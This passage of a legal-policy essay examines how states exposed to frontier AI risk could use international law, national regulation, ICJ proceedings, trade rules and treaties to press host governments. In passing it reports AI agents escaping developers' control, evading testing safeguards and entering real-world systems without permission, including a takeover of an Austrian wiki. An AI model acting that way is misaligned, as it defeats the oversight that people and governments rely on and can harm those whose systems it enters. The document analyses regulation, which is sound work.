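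Incident reporting takes little effort, and the intrusions of 2026 showed why it is needed. *Tătar* supports informing the public as well as regulators, although a government could withhold details that would help an attacker.

Licensing would let regulators set conditions before training begins. The European Court's list and the 2001 articles on prevention both include prior authorisation, but for activities whose dangers are better understood. A host state could try compulsory notification and inspections instead, and a court might accept that.

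**A power to halt** is necessary because inspectors can achieve little if a company is free to ignore them. The California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it. Druzin and colleagues doubt that a shutdown would always work against a very capable system. Regulators would therefore need to be able to stop a training run at an early warning sign, on grounds clear enough to prevent abuse.

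### American and Chinese law

American federal policy moved away from these measures in 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI safety order, which had included reporting requirements. According to Martin and Kelly, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for officials to identify and repeal federal and state rules that hinder AI development. The federal reviews set up in June 2026 were a step towards restoring supervision. In late November 2026, *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) was still urging American states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted.

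California had already done so to some extent. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it does not require a licence. Its definition of an incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably not have covered the takeover of the Austrian wiki.

China has more control before a product reaches the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But the 2023 rules mostly concern content, and they exempt research that companies do not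 offer to the public. The reporting rules focus on harm to China's own networks, economy and society.

On paper, China is therefore closer to having a licensing system and a power to halt, while California's law addresses catastrophic risk more directly. None of these rules requires a government to assess the danger to other countries before a frontier training run begins. This is the most serious gap, because assessment is the best-established part of due diligence.

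An exposed state would probably have a stronger case against the United States than against China, because the United States has far more computing power and a public record of escaped AI agents. The American government could cite its new reviews and OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That would be evidence of some care, but it would also show that the government can influence developers, making it harder to explain why it had not demanded more. China might be equally careless, but an outsider would have much less evidence to show it.

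## How governments responded in 2026 and what exposed states can do

In the autumn of 2026, dozens of governments, many of them in exposed states, discussed frontier AI in public. Their statements could help form customary law, but only if the governments treated controls on AI as a legal duty and not just as good policy. By speaking publicly, they also warned host governments of the danger, which affects how much care those host governments owe.

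### The September Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in mid-September that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then recruited other leaders for a joint statement. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes.

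The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September and contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
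- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official page listed 22 names on the first day, but two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later. The text stayed open for endorsement, so the total may have risen.

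The 20 countries have about 500 million people, or 6% of humanity. Canada was the only one of the six possible states of origin to sign. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France did not sign, nor did any Latin American country or any small island state in the Pacific or the Caribbean.

The signatories wrote that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law". The word "developed" helps exposed states because it implies that the law applies to training a model as well as using one. But the signatories didn't name a rule or accuse anyone of breaking one. They also addressed their most specific demands to companies, although the no-harm principle binds states.

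Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the Call had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). That is correct, since it creates no obligation. But it has some value as evidence, because 20 governments stated publicly that AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, so a host government could not later say that other states had never raised the danger.

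### The UN meetings in September

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give all countries the same evidence. On the day the Call appeared, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response by the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

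France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls, while France urged states to make rules together within the UN.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. These statements make China look more cooperative than the United States, but a government can easily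 support oversight in general terms until somebody proposes inspecting its own developers.

Opposing a new international institution would not release the United States or Russia from the duty of due diligence, because it is not an objection to the no-harm rule. Customary law lets each state choose how it prevents harm, so the United States could refuse to join any international body and still owe Kenya due diligence. Russia's preference for national controls is also compatible with that duty.

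The company executives at the meeting may have helped exposed states more than the diplomats did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. The United States took part in the meeting, so it can hardly deny knowing of its own developers' warnings, although those warnings are not themselves state practice.

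### Access to AI and restraint

Liberia, which hosts no frontier developer, had a seat on the Council. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences. He also warned against too much regulation and too little.

Many poorer countries have put access to AI first. In July 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The September Call includes a similar aim, since its signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

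Governments have good reason to worry about losing access to American AI models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). A hospital or bank abroad that relied on such a model could lose it because of a decision in Washington, so its government might hesitate to antagonise the United States. But the suspension also strengthens the legal case against the United States, because it shows that the American government can stop a company from offering a frontier model.

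A country can consistently ask for both access to AI and restraint in its development. Kenya, for example, could ask for cheap use of today's models and for outside testing of much more powerful ones. Its case would be weaker if it demanded that developers publish the weights of their most powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The United States could then reply that Kenya had asked for the risk it complained about. Kenya would avoid this problem by asking for computing services and expert evaluators instead.

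### The Paris declaration and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta and the American, Chinese and British governments were not among the signatories that day.

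The signatories agreed that frontier models cross borders in their development, use and impact, and that their risks are "therefore inherently global". France and Canada are both possible states of origin, so either would now find it awkward to argue that an accident at one of its developers was purely domestic. Their agreement supports the second step of the argument about AGI, that the risk reaches other countries, but does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

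The declaration's most specific promise is to publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. That would help a government like Kenya's, which cannot afford to test frontier models itself. The companies also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in a country whose authorities have set none. The published texts differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

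The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked any means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Because the signatories wrote "we commit", an exposed state might try to enforce it by citing the Nuclear Tests judgment, which held that a state's public statements can legally bind it. This would probably fail, because governments that meant to be bound could have signed a treaty.

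On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. All six possible states of origin belong to the G20. Kenya does not, though the African Union has a seat.

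The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact or reduce it to generalities. But a precise text could have legal effects even if it were not binding, because the 2025 climate opinion allows courts to use non-binding norms to decide what due diligence requires. If all six governments agreed that developers should report an escaped AI agent within 24 hours, any of them that let its companies wait four months would look careless. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. That order is risky for Britain because its duty to regulate does not depend on what other governments agree.

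### Whether any of this is opinio juris

In the main statements of that autumn, governments urged a policy without claiming that customary law already requires it. The September signatories "call for" tests and would "explore" an institution, and the Paris signatories referred to a shared responsibility but did not mention a legal duty owed to other states. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He too was proposing rules that do not yet exist, and he speaks for the UN, not for a state.

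The phrase "in line with international law" comes closest to a legal claim. It shows that 20 governments think some international law applies to AI development, which hardly any government would deny. A statement with more legal value might be: "Customary international law requires every state to assess the risk that a frontier training run on its territory poses to other states." Kenya could say this in a diplomatic note to Washington or a speech at the UN.

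An explicit claim would also put pressure on the state receiving it to respond. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a state's failure to react over time may count as acceptance of a rule, if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A diplomatic note would require the United States to answer, which the September Call did not, and an American denial would at least make clear what the two governments disagreed about.

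As part of its current work on due diligence, the Commission has asked states for examples of their practice. Any of the 20 signatories could reply that it considers the duty to cover frontier AI, and describe what it requires of its own companies. If only countries without frontier developers did so, their replies would be good evidence of belief but weak evidence of practice, so Canada's reply would carry particular weight.

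### Suing a host state

A lawsuit needs the host state's consent, and few of the likely defendants have given it in advance. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, after the dispute over its nuclear tests. China and South Korea have no such acceptance in force.

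The United Kingdom and Canada accept the Court's jurisdiction, but both exclude disputes with other Commonwealth members. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore are members, so none of them could sue either country on that basis. Norway might be able to, if the dispute fell outside the other exclusions. A case against the United Kingdom over its AI institute's tests could clarify the law for everyone, but it would not restrain any developer in California.

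### Requesting an advisory opinion

Exposed states have a better chance of getting an advisory opinion. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can ask the Court any legal question, and no country has a veto. In 1994 it voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask about nuclear weapons. Getting 78 votes for a question about AI would take almost four times as many countries as signed the September Call on its first day.

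The Assembly should make the request itself rather than leave it to a specialised UN agency. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons because it was outside the agency's field. The International Telecommunication Union, which deals with digital networks, could face the same objection if it asked about AGI.

Time is a bigger problem. The Court gave its climate opinion 28 months after the Assembly's request, and Vanuatu had campaigned for 18 months before the request. At the same pace, a question sent in January 2027 would not get an answer until May 2029. But the Court took only ten months to answer an urgent question about Israel's obligations towards UN agencies and aid to Palestinians, in October 2025.

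The judges might also hold that the duty of prevention covers only environmental harm, and host governments would then cite the opinion against complaints about AI. A cautious request would keep to better-established duties and ask what states must do to assess dangerous AI projects and warn other countries. The UN scientific panel could supply evidence, as the IPCC did in the climate case, but its first warnings are weaker evidence than decades of measurements. It would probably be sensible to wait for at least one full report from the panel, but not for scientists to agree on the size of the risk.

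### Countermeasures

If the United States had breached its duty, Kenya could suspend a duty it owes the United States, such as granting American airlines landing rights under an aviation agreement. International lawyers call this a countermeasure. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, Kenya could use one only to make the United States comply, not to punish it. Kenya would first have to ask the United States to comply and, except in urgent cases, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. The measure would also have to be proportionate and could not involve force or violate basic human rights.

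Kenya would take a risk by judging its own case. If a tribunal later decided that the no-harm principle did not cover the risk from AGI, or that the United States had been careful enough, Kenya would have broken the aviation agreement without an excuse. The law on AGI is too unsettled for a small state to take that chance lightly. The United States could also do far more damage to Kenya's economy in return.

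Kenya can avoid the legal risk by doing something unfriendly that no treaty forbids, such as cancelling a state visit or choosing another supplier for government AI services. It would not need to prove a breach. Such steps would probably not change American policy unless many countries took them together.

### Rules on access to markets

A state can set safety conditions for products sold on its territory, as the EU does in its AI Act, even if the seller's government objects. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally treat foreign and domestic products alike and avoid restricting trade more than necessary. A rule requiring independent tests of every highly capable model would have a good chance of complying, but a ban on American models alone would be much harder to defend.

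Small markets have little influence over developers on their own. Suppose a developer earned $20 million a year in Kenya and independent testing cost $200 million a year. The developer would leave Kenya rather than pay. If 30 countries where it earned a combined $2 billion a year required the same test, it would pay. The September signatories have already asked for common standards, so a shared testing requirement would be a natural next step. Aguirre goes further and urges every country to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

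These rules are weakest against a company that isn't trying to sell the dangerous system. A developer could build AGI for its own research and never offer it in Europe or Africa. Regulators could respond by making market access depend on how a company trains all its models, including those it keeps to itself. The company would probably challenge this as an attempt to regulate conduct abroad, and its home government might retaliate. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that requires a company to disclose serious incidents anywhere in the world as a condition of selling its products.

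### Supply-chain leverage

The Netherlands signed both the September and Paris statements. It is also home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts some of ASML's exports to China. In principle, it could also refuse to license machine exports to chipmakers unless the chipmakers' customers accepted safety inspections.

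World trade rules generally prohibit export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. The Netherlands could invoke it, but would have to explain how AI fits, because the text refers to matters such as nuclear materials, arms and emergencies in international relations. The practical obstacles are greater. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the United States leverage, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for defence. Developers could also keep using the chips they already have, so a ban would put pressure on them only slowly.

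Most exposed states have no comparable leverage. Kenya could still set conditions for data centres on its soil, including a right to inspect large training runs. Developers might build elsewhere, so this would work better if neighbouring countries agreed on the same conditions. Setting these conditions would also be part of Kenya's duty as the state of origin under the no-harm principle.

### A treaty

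A treaty could remove most of the legal doubts about whether the duty covers AI, how much testing is enough and who may inspect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty covering development above a threshold of computing power. It would require audits of models, information security and company governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The institution suggested in the September Call would be much weaker, since it could convene states but would have no stated power to stop anyone.

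The main difficulty is getting the host states to join. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons or given up its weapons because of it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would similarly not cover most frontier developers. It could still bind its members to a common market test, shared incident reports and joint funding for evaluators, which would strengthen their other means of pressure.

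Host governments might accept a narrow treaty sooner than a broad one. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That would reduce one serious risk but would not address accidents or loss of control. Exposed states could ask for a notification duty in the same treaty, modelled on the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. They could also draft stricter limits on training that take effect only once both the United States and China have ratified them, so that neither would have to restrain its developers unless the other did too.
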